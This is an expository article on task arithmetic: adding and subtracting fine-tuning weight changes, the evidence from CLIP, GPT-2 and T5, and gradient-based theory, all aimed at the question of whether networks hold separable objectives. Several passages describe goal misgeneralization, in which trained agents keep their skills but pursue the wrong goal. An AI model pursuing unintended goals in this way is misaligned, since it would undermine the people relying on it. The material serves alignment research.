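# Task Arithmetic and Whether Neural Networks Have Separable Objectives

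## Task vectors and the question of separable objectives

Task arithmetic is a method for editing neural networks by adding and subtracting changes in their weights. Researchers train copies of a trained network further on different tasks and record how each copy's weights change. Each set of changes is called a task vector. They then add several vectors to the original network to give it several skills, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour such as writing toxic text. The method works surprisingly often. If adding a vector introduces a behaviour and subtracting it removes that behaviour, perhaps the network holds its skills, and even its objectives, as distinct parts. Another possible explanation is that the effects of small changes to almost any smooth function roughly add up, whatever its internal structure.

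### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets the weights using a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training, usually briefly, on something narrower. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, built as the product of two thin matrices. This correction is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so task arithmetic applies to it too. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in an environment, and training reinforces behavior that earns a numerical reward. Large language models often go through several of these stages. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann,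 2022) takes as its standard case a model that developers first pre-train and then fine-tune by reinforcement learning, with a reward function learned from human feedback.

The term "task vector" comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

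and the edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ is the model under edit and λ, the scaling coefficient, is a number that researchers usually choose by trying several values on held-out data. With θ = θ_pre and λ = 1 the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

In a toy network with two weights, (1.0, 2.0), fine-tuning on task A moves the weights to (1.3, 1.9), so τ_A = (0.3, −0.1). Fine-tuning a fresh copy on task B gives (0.9, 2.4), so τ_B = (−0.1, 0.4). Adding both vectors to the original weights produces (1.2, 2.3) at full strength and (1.1, 2.15) at half strength. Subtracting τ_A from the original weights produces (0.7, 2.1). Real models have millions or billions of weights, but the operation is the same. Adding several vectors is one form of merging, which combines fine-tuned models into one without further training.

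Adding weights in this way makes sense only between networks of the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models that shared their pre-trained starting weights. The shared start matters because neurons have no fixed order. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. In two networks trained from separate random starts, neurons in the same position generally do different things, so averaging the networks mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from a common base mostly avoid this problem, partly because pre-training has already fixed the arrangement of neurons, as Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging*.

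The usual measure of compatibility is linear mode connectivity. Two networks have it when every model on the straight line between their weights performs at least as well as the average of the two endpoints. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders and measured the error along the line between them. When the copies shared only their initialization, all but the smallest network lacked connectivity, and error between the endpoints rose to the level of random guessing. This rise in error disappeared when the copies also shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, use a looser definition, under which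 the models in between need only match the worse endpoint. Both definitions cover only models between the two endpoints. Subtracting a task vector, or adding two at full strength, produces a model outside that range, so connectivity alone is not enough to explain why those operations work.

"Task vector" also has an unrelated meaning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses it for a vector that a language model computes while processing a few worked examples in its prompt. Researchers extract this vector from the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers of a single run. In-context learning involves no weight updates (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025). In work on task arithmetic, the term always means a weight difference.

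### Objectives and capabilities

An objective is what a system's behaviour is directed at, and a capability is a skill it can use to get there. The clearest evidence that one can fail without the other is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which had always earned full reward in training.

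*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both sorts of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the agent was shown the scene upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed competently and accumulated penalties, which is a failure of goal. The paper counts a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. It attributes a goal to the system if the system's behaviour already fits that goal without tuning. This definition doesn't require an internal representation of the goal, whereas separability requires the objective to have a particular place in the weights. An agent can therefore have an objective in the behavioural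 sense without having a separable one.

Some agents have a separable objective by design. PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, learns one model that predicts how actions change the world and another that predicts reward, then picks actions it predicts will lead to high reward. Replacing the reward model would direct the same predictive skill toward a different end. If the reward model is biased, better predictions only make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

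If ordinary networks were built like this, developers could inspect an objective directly, or replace it without retraining the skills. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes an alignment strategy that relies on networks having this structure. The strategy is to find the network's internal search process and its concept of the desired target, then rewire the search process to point at that concept. Task arithmetic would be a cruder way to achieve the same result. It requires no understanding of the internals, only a fine-tuning run to instil the objective, followed by a subtraction of weights.

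Findings from inside small agents are only partly encouraging. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent from Langosco's team that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner and sometimes headed for that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the agent to a spot of their choosing by changing a single number in one of those channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer. Moving the actual cheese still worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must carry the same information. The edit also changes only where the network registers the cheese, not what the agent seeks. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar outcome. The investigator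 found some goal-specific reflexes and could partly redirect them, but did not find goal-directed reasoning to retarget.

Inferring an agent's objective from the part that evaluates situations can lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour. The CoinRun agent has a "critic", which estimates how promising a situation is, and an "actor", which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave its highest scores just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

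Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that networks directly encode goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. If many different weight settings can realise the same goal, there may be no single direction to subtract. Task arithmetic has an advantage over this probe, because it measures weights against a known starting point. The "goals" in the experiment were also minimal, since each only required telling apart points drawn from two random distributions.

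The literature on task arithmetic is similarly loose. For Ilharco and colleagues, a task is a dataset plus a loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during fine-tuning. Recognising handwritten digits and sorting satellite photographs are both tasks in this sense. Neither is yet a goal, meaning something a system would pursue by different means as circumstances changed. A loss function determines which way training pushes the weights, but the trained network can still end up directed at something else, as the CoinRun agent did even though its reward was correct. A merged model that handles both digits and satellite photographs is therefore evidence about skills, and drawing conclusions about objectives from it takes a further step.

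*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) shows that combining behaviours can give a different result from combining goals, even when each behaviour is ideal for its own goal. For example, suppose a rat in one situation wants a big cheese and a small blue one on the way to it. In another situation, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, which lies along a different route. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that had the combined goal would plan a path through all three.

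### Three readings of successful arithmetic

According to the separable-component reading, task arithmetic works because the network has distinct parts for distinct tasks or objectives. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give a precise version of this for tasks. In their ideal case, classifying cars and reading digits depend on disjoint sets of features, and each feature corresponds to a column of a weight matrix. They prove that this would keep task vectors from interfering with one another and put the columns for different tasks at right angles. The angles between columns in CLIP, a model of images and text, cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This is weak support, because the angles between independent random vectors with hundreds of entries do the same. Liu and colleagues say that the ideal rarely holds, because real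 tasks share features. Their proof also assumes that the network responds linearly to the change in weights, an assumption it shares with the main rival explanation.

That rival, the local-linearity reading, says that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a first-order approximation describes the result:

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre)

Here f is the network's output on input x, and ∇f lists how strongly that output responds to each weight. Two task vectors then produce the sum of their separate effects, regardless of which weights they change. If the toy network's output is the product of its two weights, it starts at 2. Vector A alone raises the output by 0.47 and vector B alone by 0.16. Adding these predicts a rise of 0.63 for the pair, but the actual rise is 0.76. The extra 0.13 is interference, the part of the merged behaviour that the separate effects do not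 predict. Doubling both vectors quadruples the interference to 0.52, while the sum of the separate effects rises to 1.12, a little less than double. For small changes to this network, adding the separate effects is nearly accurate even though neither weight is specific to one task.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that linearity could not fully account for their results and proposed a third interpretation. They argue that task arithmetic requires each task vector to change the network's outputs only on its own task's inputs, a property they call weight disentanglement. This property concerns outputs, so a network could have it with or without separate internal parts. It also doesn't require the effect on each task's inputs to be linear in the weights.

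The readings overlap, but they lead to different expectations once an experiment leaves the comfortable case of small edits and unrelated tasks.

| What changes | Separable components | Local linearity | Effects confined to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scaling coefficients grow | One part gets stronger and the others stay intact | Additivity breaks down, with interference growing roughly as the square of the coefficient | Other tasks' inputs stay unaffected, within whatever range the property holds |
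| (b) Two objectives govern the same inputs | The model pursues both, trading one off against the other | The two shifts in output add, whether or not the sum serves either objective | No prediction, because the property assumes separate inputs |
| (c) The prompts change | The objective carries over wherever it is relevant | Effects still add where the approximation holds; what each effect will be is left open | The model reverts to its pre-trained behaviour |
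| (d) The network was never pre-trained | Failure, if pre-training is what builds the parts | Failure if training moves the weights far; success possible in extremely wide networks | No prediction without a further account of where the property comes from |
| (e) Someone tries to bring a subtracted behaviour back | Slow relearning, if subtraction removed the part | Quick return after a little training | Possible return on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data |

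Early results on scaling fit local linearity better than self-contained parts. In the CLIP models that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested, tasks barely interfered with each other near the starting weights but interacted heavily once both coefficients exceeded 1. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that, without pre-training, adding task vectors to vision transformers, a common type of image network, gives accuracy hardly better than chance. This result does little to decide between the two readings, because pre-training could build distinct parts or simply bring the weights to a point from which fine-tuning needs only a short step.

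The hardest test of whether objectives are separable is to combine two that apply to the same inputs. Classifying digits and classifying satellite photographs involve different images, but a preference for brief answers and a preference for thorough ones both bear on nearly every prompt a chatbot receives. Abel and Ho's rat example suggests checking, in such cases, whether the merged model finds the path a planner with both goals would choose or something like the average of two paths.

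After subtracting a task vector, researchers can use new prompts or brief further training to test whether the network is still capable of the behaviour. Adding the vector back at the same strength can't test this, because it restores the original weights exactly under any interpretation. If the behaviour returns after a little tuning, then by Shah and colleagues' definition the network was capable of it all along, and the subtraction changed only its default behaviour.

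## The first experiments: adding, subtracting and combining weight changes

Ilharco and colleagues tested adding and subtracting task vectors. They also tested analogies, which combine three task vectors to approximate a fourth without training on the fourth task's data. They used CLIP and two families of language model, GPT-2 and T5. How much the results show about the parts of a network depends on the controls and on how the researchers chose the scaling coefficients.

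### Subtracting a task vector

In the image experiment, the researchers tried to remove CLIP's ability to do a particular classification task. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without special training, by comparing each picture with the categories' names. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks: classifying car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of satellite images. They subtracted each task vector separately from the original model, then measured the resulting model's accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that served as the control.

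For the text experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic online comments. The comments came from Civil Comments, a dataset that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and only those rated above 0.8 were used. The researchers subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, generated 1,000 texts with the edited model, and counted how many an automatic classifier flagged as toxic. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

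The table gives results for the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and for GPT-2 Large.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on the eight target tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target data | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector applied | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
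| Gradient ascent on the target data | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | – | – | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random vector matched the task vector's size layer by layer. On images, both lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but the random vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. On text, the random vector changed almost nothing. The task vector's effect therefore depends on its direction, not just its size.

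Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the target data by increasing the loss. It eliminated toxic text by destroying the model's ability to write, which shows that a low score on the target behaviour is easy to get and means little without a control task. The comparison with subtraction was uneven, though, because the researchers scaled the task vector to protect the control task but used gradient ascent at full strength. In image experiments, when Ilharco and colleagues also scaled back the weight change from gradient ascent, it gave better trade-offs than subtraction. Selective forgetting therefore doesn't require reversing the weight change that taught the task.

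Training on non-toxic comments tested whether further training on inoffensive online text would work as well as subtraction. It reduced toxicity less than subtraction did and raised perplexity more, although the difference in toxicity was one percentage point. Subtraction was less effective on smaller models. Toxic generations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

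The side effects were small partly because the researchers chose scaling coefficients that limited them. For images, they used the largest coefficient, up to 1, that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For text, they used the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, and GPT-2 Large ended up exactly at that limit. The experiments therefore show how far the target behaviour fell within these limits.

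The measured damage also depends on the control dataset. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) repeated the image subtraction on four CLIP-style models, using low-rank fine-tuning and coefficients fixed in advance. At full strength, accuracy fell by 30.1 points on the target tasks and by only 1.6 on ImageNet. It fell by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a loss that testing on ImageNet alone would have missed.

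In some of the original image experiments, subtracting the weight change lowered accuracy further than removing an ability would. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model with no information about digits would be guessing among ten answers and would be right about 10% of the time. A model can score well below that only if its answers still depend on which digit is in the picture, so the edited model must still carry information about digits. Moving backwards along a direction that ties digits to their labels would have this effect, because it would shift answers away from the correct ones. Deleting the part of the model that reads digits would instead leave accuracy near 10%.

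Subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. It lowered scene recognition accuracy only from 68.3% to 50.8%, for example. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that overlap between scenes and ImageNet categories was the cause, but excluding the overlapping categories made little difference. They acknowledge that a behaviour is harder to subtract when the model already shows it strongly. GPT-2 rarely produced toxic text to begin with, so the toxicity experiment is weak evidence about whether subtraction can remove an objective that already governs most of what a model does.

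### Adding task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues compared results across tasks of different difficulty by dividing the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of a specialist, a model fine-tuned on that task alone. Adding the vectors for two image tasks preserved 98.9% of specialist accuracy on average. The best model with all eight vectors reached 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight datasets reached 99.4%, so one network can learn all eight tasks well, and most of the merged model's shortfall comes from merging.

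A published curve shows average accuracy rising as more vectors are added to the sum, partly because the sum then covers more of the tested tasks. Every point on the curve averages over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are missing from the sum. Before any fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 already reaches about 69% of specialist accuracy across the eight tasks. If each vector raised its own task to 100% of specialist accuracy and had no effect on the others, the average would still climb from 69% to 100%, or almost 4 points per vector. When the researchers averaged only over tasks whose vectors they had included, small sets of vectors came close to the specialists, and the gap widened as the sets grew.

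Losses can be much larger on individual tasks. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives results by task for a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. With all eight vectors added, the model averages 69.0%, compared with 90.5% for the specialists. It scores 55.3% on scenes and 54.9% on car models, which is worse than the original model's 63.2% and 59.6% without fine-tuning, even though the eight vectors include one for each of these tasks. This should not happen if each vector supplied a self-contained part.

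Ilharco and colleagues multiplied the sum of the vectors by a single coefficient, and values from 0.3 to 0.5 usually came close to the best result. With two vectors and a coefficient of 0.5, the merged weights are the average of the two specialists' weights. The accuracy of this merged model has a correlation of 0.99 with that of an ensemble, which runs both specialists and averages their outputs.

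That match fits the local-linearity reading. If a network's outputs were perfectly linear in its weights, averaging the weights would give the same result as averaging the outputs. The match is only suggestive, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, hurt merged models more than it hurt the specialists. This also fits the local-linearity reading, because larger steps tend to carry the weights further from their starting point, where a linear approximation is less reliable.

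Addition also worked on language models that other people had trained. The researchers downloaded six versions of T5 from Hugging Face, a public repository, each specialised in a task such as judging film reviews or summarising news. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average, and some outperformed the specialists. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic gave steadily better results as more fine-tuned models were merged. With four or more, the merged model reliably beat the best single fine-tuned model in three of four model families. Performance in that study is an average over several benchmarks, so some of this gain may again come from coverage, with different models contributing strength on different benchmarks.

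### Analogies

The analogy experiments come closest to separating a training objective from the material used to train it. Suppose a developer wants a model that can tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer can fine-tune one copy of the model on sentiment, using the labelled Amazon reviews. Two more copies can learn language modelling, which here means predicting the next stretch of text, from unlabelled reviews on each site. The missing vector is then estimated as

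τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, language modelling) − τ(Amazon, language modelling)

Both language-modelling vectors should include whatever change comes from learning to predict text. Subtracting the Amazon vector from the Yelp vector should cancel this change and leave the difference between the two kinds of review. Adding that difference to the Amazon sentiment vector should adapt it to Yelp reviews while keeping the sentiment objective.

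The calculation is exact if every task vector is the sum of a part for the text, a, and a part for the objective, b:

(a_Amazon + b_sentiment) + (a_Yelp + b_modelling) − (a_Amazon + b_modelling) = a_Yelp + b_sentiment

Combining weight changes goes wrong to the extent that the parts depend on each other, for instance if learning sentiment from Yelp reviews changes the weights differently from learning it from Amazon reviews.

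For T5-base, the Amazon sentiment vector alone gave 92.3% accuracy on Yelp reviews. The analogy raised this to 93.0%, and training directly on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%. The analogy closed nearly two-thirds of the gap, but the gap was only 1.1 points, so almost everything the model needed for Yelp had already carried over from Amazon without the analogy. Across three sizes of T5, with either Yelp or Amazon as the target, the analogy improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

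The tuning makes these gains harder to interpret. Ilharco and colleagues used one coefficient for the sentiment vector and another for the two language-modelling vectors, and tried eleven values of each. The best settings gave more weight to sentiment, whereas the formula weights all three vectors equally. One of the 121 combinations, with sentiment at 1 and language modelling at 0, is the baseline model. The researchers therefore had 120 chances to improve on the baseline, and could fall back on it if none succeeded. The comparison also doesn't include a version that adds the Yelp vector without subtracting the Amazon one, so it can't show that the subtraction helped.

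Park and Cho made that missing comparison for images. In the original experiment, Ilharco and colleagues used four groups of images, made by crossing two sets of object categories with two styles, photographs and sketches. Combining vectors from three of the groups raised CLIP's accuracy on the fourth by 3.4 points on average, roughly the benefit of a hundred labelled examples. Park and Cho built a similar test with six CLIP-style models. The full analogy raised accuracy from 89.99% to 90.90%, while leaving out the subtraction gave 91.05%. Even that was only about a tenth of a point above the better of the two added vectors alone, a difference within the noise. A second test, with categories and styles chosen to favour the analogy, gave much the same result.

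This retest shows that an analogy can beat the original model even when the subtracted vector contributes nothing, because a related task vector often helps by itself. It doesn't show that every analogy fails, since the models started near 90%, which left little room for improvement, and the coefficients were not tuned.

The most striking of the original analogies has a similar weakness. The researchers combined vectors for pictures of queens, men and women, and the largest CLIP model's accuracy at recognising kings rose from 0% to 100%. But to imitate learning a new concept, they had labelled the new category "something" in every fine-tuning run. A model that had learned to label any picture of a person "something" would also score 100%.

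Researchers still use analogies to transfer changes of style. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) takes the weight change between models trained on synthetic and real Italian handwriting and applies it to a model trained on synthetic Spanish handwriting. All of these models have the same objective, reading text, so success is evidence about separating domains, not about moving an objective.

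### Angles between task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues also measured the angles between task vectors, using cosine similarity:

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = τ_A · τ_B / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs of CLIP tasks were close to 0. The values were largest between tasks that involve reading digits and between the two satellite image collections. The researchers speculated that near-orthogonality allows task vectors to be added with little interference.

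As with the columns of CLIP's weight matrices, random vectors would also be nearly at right angles, so the right angles do not show that each task has its own part of the network. The products of two random vectors' matching entries are as often positive as negative, and over many entries they largely cancel out. If the vectors have n entries, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) uses this result for vectors of 1,024 entries, where the standard deviation is about 0.03. With 100 million entries, it is 0.0001.

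A high cosine is more informative than a low one. In a simulation in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), noisy copies of the same underlying vector stayed aligned in high dimensions, while unrelated vectors became perpendicular. The higher cosines among the digit tasks are therefore good evidence that those tasks share something. The low cosines between other pairs of tasks are equally compatible with the tasks changing separate parts of the network and with them changing the same parts in unrelated directions.

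Repeated fine-tuning on the same task gives a more realistic baseline than random vectors. Park and Cho fine-tuned models on one task several times with different random seeds. The weight changes had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.24, although their effects on how the model matched images to text had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.026 between low-rank adapters that made nearly identical predictions. It attributes this to one of the two thin matrices in each adapter, which starts with random values and barely changes, so every run stays within its own random set of directions. The original CLIP vectors came from ordinary fine-tuning, where repeated runs may align better.

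Some recent work omits this baseline. *ACLArena* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on four domains in turn, including mathematics and e-commerce. The cosines between the weight changes from the four stages were no larger than 0.004, and the paper concludes that each domain has an essentially independent direction. That may be right, but without a second run on one of the domains, we can't tell whether the low cosines come from differences between the domains or would appear between any two training runs.

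Perpendicular changes can also interfere with each other. In the earlier toy network, the output is the product of the two weights. Starting from (1, 2), adding 0.3 to the first weight raises the output by 0.6, and adding 0.4 to the second raises it by 0.4. The two changes are perpendicular, but together they raise the output by 1.12 instead of 1.0.

Liu and colleagues identify a more relevant angle. Under the linear approximation, task B leaves task A alone if

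τ_B · ∇f(x) = 0 for every input x belonging to task A

This compares B's weight change with the weights that A's outputs are sensitive to, and doesn't use A's own task vector. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* that forcing adapters to be orthogonal did not make their learned concepts combine cleanly. Researchers have to measure directly whether any such geometric property predicts interference.

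### What the toxicity test measured

Of these experiments, the one on GPT-2 comes closest to removing a disposition, but it mainly measured how often a classifier flagged the model's output as toxic. The researchers began each text with the words "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic continuations more likely. The number of toxic texts fell from 48 in a thousand to 8, which could mean that the model had lost the ability to write them or that it had become less likely to do so after this kind of opening. Tests with a wider range of prompts also showed a reduction, but Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge considerable room for improvement on the most provocative ones.

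It is also unclear what the subtracted vector contained. Training on toxic comments teaches a model to predict their vocabulary, topics and informal style as well as their hostility, which doesn't require a goal of offending anyone. The main check for side effects was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which could stay almost unchanged even if the subtraction made the model worse at reasoning or conversation.

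Damirchi and colleagues report results for the same kind of subtraction on LLaMA-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, with tests of ability as controls. The toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on a benchmark of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, which covers subtler hate speech. The average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5, mostly because the score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 39.0 to 30.1.

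The team then removed whatever the toxicity vectors had in common with unrelated fine-tuning runs, such as one on physics texts, and subtracted only the remainder. Toxicity fell further, to 5.9 and 32.1, and the average ability score stayed above 34. Evidently, much of the original damage came from changes that had little to do with toxicity. This somewhat supports the idea of a direction more specific to toxic text, though such a direction need not be a separate part of the network. Both teams measured toxicity straight after the edit, so neither result shows whether a little more training would bring the behaviour back.

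## Theory: why small weight changes add up without separate parts

When a network is trained on several tasks at once, the algorithm calculates at each step the weight changes that would reduce the error on each task, adds them together and applies the total. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) shows that task arithmetic does nearly the same thing, except that it trains on each task separately and adds the changes together at the end. The argument doesn't depend on where in the network the changes occur, so it applies whether or not the network has distinct parts for distinct tasks.

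### A task vector as a gradient

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, by the gradient times the learning rate η. In full-batch gradient descent every step uses all the training examples, so one step is also one epoch, a complete pass through the data. After one such step on task t, the task vector is

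τ_t = −η ∇L_t(θ_pre)

Adding the vectors for several tasks, with scaling coefficient λ, gives

θ_pre + λ Σ τ_t = θ_pre − λη Σ ∇L_t(θ_pre)

The right-hand side is also the result of one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, with learning rate λη. The equality is exact for any network whose loss has a gradient, even if the network's internals don't divide into separate parts. Merging and joint training therefore reach the same weights, but this doesn't show that a model with those weights performs well. Similarly, subtracting a one-step task vector is the same as taking one step of gradient ascent on that task's loss.

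From the second step on, the two procedures diverge. Each separately trained copy computes its gradient at its own weights, while joint training computes all the gradients at one shared set of weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that the difference after k steps is proportional to η², apart from smaller terms. The theorem as printed is

θ_merged = θ_joint + η²C + O(η³)

The term C combines two quantities. The mismatch, r_t = λ Σ_s ∇L_s − ∇L_t, is the difference between the scaled joint gradient and the gradient for task t alone. The curvature, H_t, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient for task t changes as the weights move. After two steps,

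C = Σ_t H_t r_t

with everything evaluated at the starting weights. Each further step adds a similar term, in which the mismatches from earlier steps have accumulated. If the losses had no curvature, their gradients would be the same everywhere, and merging would match joint training after any number of steps.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Task A has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Task B has the loss ½(w − 3)², which is lowest at 3. Their gradients are w − 1 and w − 3. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, training goes as follows.

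| Steps | Trained on A alone | Trained on B alone | Sum of the two task vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Until convergence | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The task vectors add even though the single shared weight has no separate parts. After one step, their sum exactly equals the joint step. After two steps, the sum is too high by 4η², or 0.04.

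The example also shows a sign error in the printed theorem. At the start, the joint gradient is −4 and the separate gradients are −1 and −3, so the mismatches are −3 and −1. Both curvatures are 1, so C is −4. The printed formula puts the merged weight at 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68, but the true value is 0.76. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with −λη²C instead, which gives the right answer. Crisostomi, one of the paper's co-authors, repeats the plus sign in his thesis. The main result still holds, since the gap still shrinks with the square of the learning rate, but the error reverses the gap's direction. In the example, the merged weight moves further than the jointly trained weight, because each copy is still far from its own target and keeps moving quickly, while the jointly trained weight has already covered more of the distance and slows down.

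After long training, the overshoot is so large that the merged weight of 4 has a total loss of 5, the same as the untrained weight. Halving the sum brings the weight back to 2, the best joint solution. This may partly explain why Ilharco and colleagues got their best results with coefficients well below 1.

Averaging works perfectly here only because the two losses have equal curvature. If task A's loss were (w − 1)², which curves twice as sharply, then after two steps with λ = ½ the merged weight would be 0.465 and the jointly trained weight 0.4625. The paper's main text gives an upper limit on C for simple feed-forward classifiers that contains the factor |λT − 1|, where T is the number of tasks. This would wrongly make C zero whenever the task vectors are averaged. The appendix has |λT + 1| instead, which avoids the problem. Both versions grow with k(k − 1)/2, roughly the square of the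 number of steps, so a small learning rate is not enough to keep the gap small if training continues for long.

The theorem also doesn't cover Adam and its variants, which are used for most fine-tuning of large models. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves a weight by about η regardless of how steep the loss is. In the example, the exact match would fail at the first step, because tasks A and B would each move the weight by 0.1, for a sum of 0.2, while joint training would move it by only 0.1.

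### Evidence from image models

Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the theory holds in practice on seven image-classification benchmarks. Merging models after a single epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging models trained to convergence. The first epoch also accounted for the largest share of the total gradient size, though less clearly for textures and for one of the satellite-image datasets. They report that gradients from the first five epochs kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first epoch, so later training mostly continued in the same direction.

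In the thesis, Crisostomi describes the alignment differently, as the cosine between the first epoch's weight change and the cumulative change up to each later epoch. The reported cosines are above 0.8 at the second epoch and above 0.6 through the tenth. Some of this alignment is automatic, because the cumulative change includes the first epoch's change. If the second epoch moved the weights at right angles to the first, and three-quarters as far, the cosine would still be 0.8. An epoch of ordinary fine-tuning also contains many updates on small batches of data, so even a one-epoch task vector isn't a single gradient.

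An earlier method from the same group tests the gradient account more directly. It alternates short fine-tuning runs with merging, using each merged model as the next starting point. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, merging more often gave better results. The gradient account predicts this, because merging after every full-batch step is equivalent to joint training. In the one-weight example, merging after each step gives 0.72 after two steps, the same as joint training.

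These results can explain why task vectors add up even if the network has no separate parts, but they don't rule such parts out. The gradient for one task could fall mostly on one group of weights and the gradient for another task on a different group. Adding the two vectors would match a step of joint training whether or not the gradients were separated this way.

### When addition and subtraction provably work

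Selective subtraction demands more of the network than addition does. For a small step, adding task A's vector changes task B's loss by about

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

If the two gradients point in similar directions, adding A's vector helps B and subtracting it hurts B. In the one-weight example, subtracting A's first task vector raises A's loss from 0.5 to 0.605, as intended, but it also raises B's loss from 4.5 to 4.805. This is unavoidable with one weight, but a network with many weights can avoid it if the gradients are nearly at right angles, which is possible even when both tasks use the same weights.

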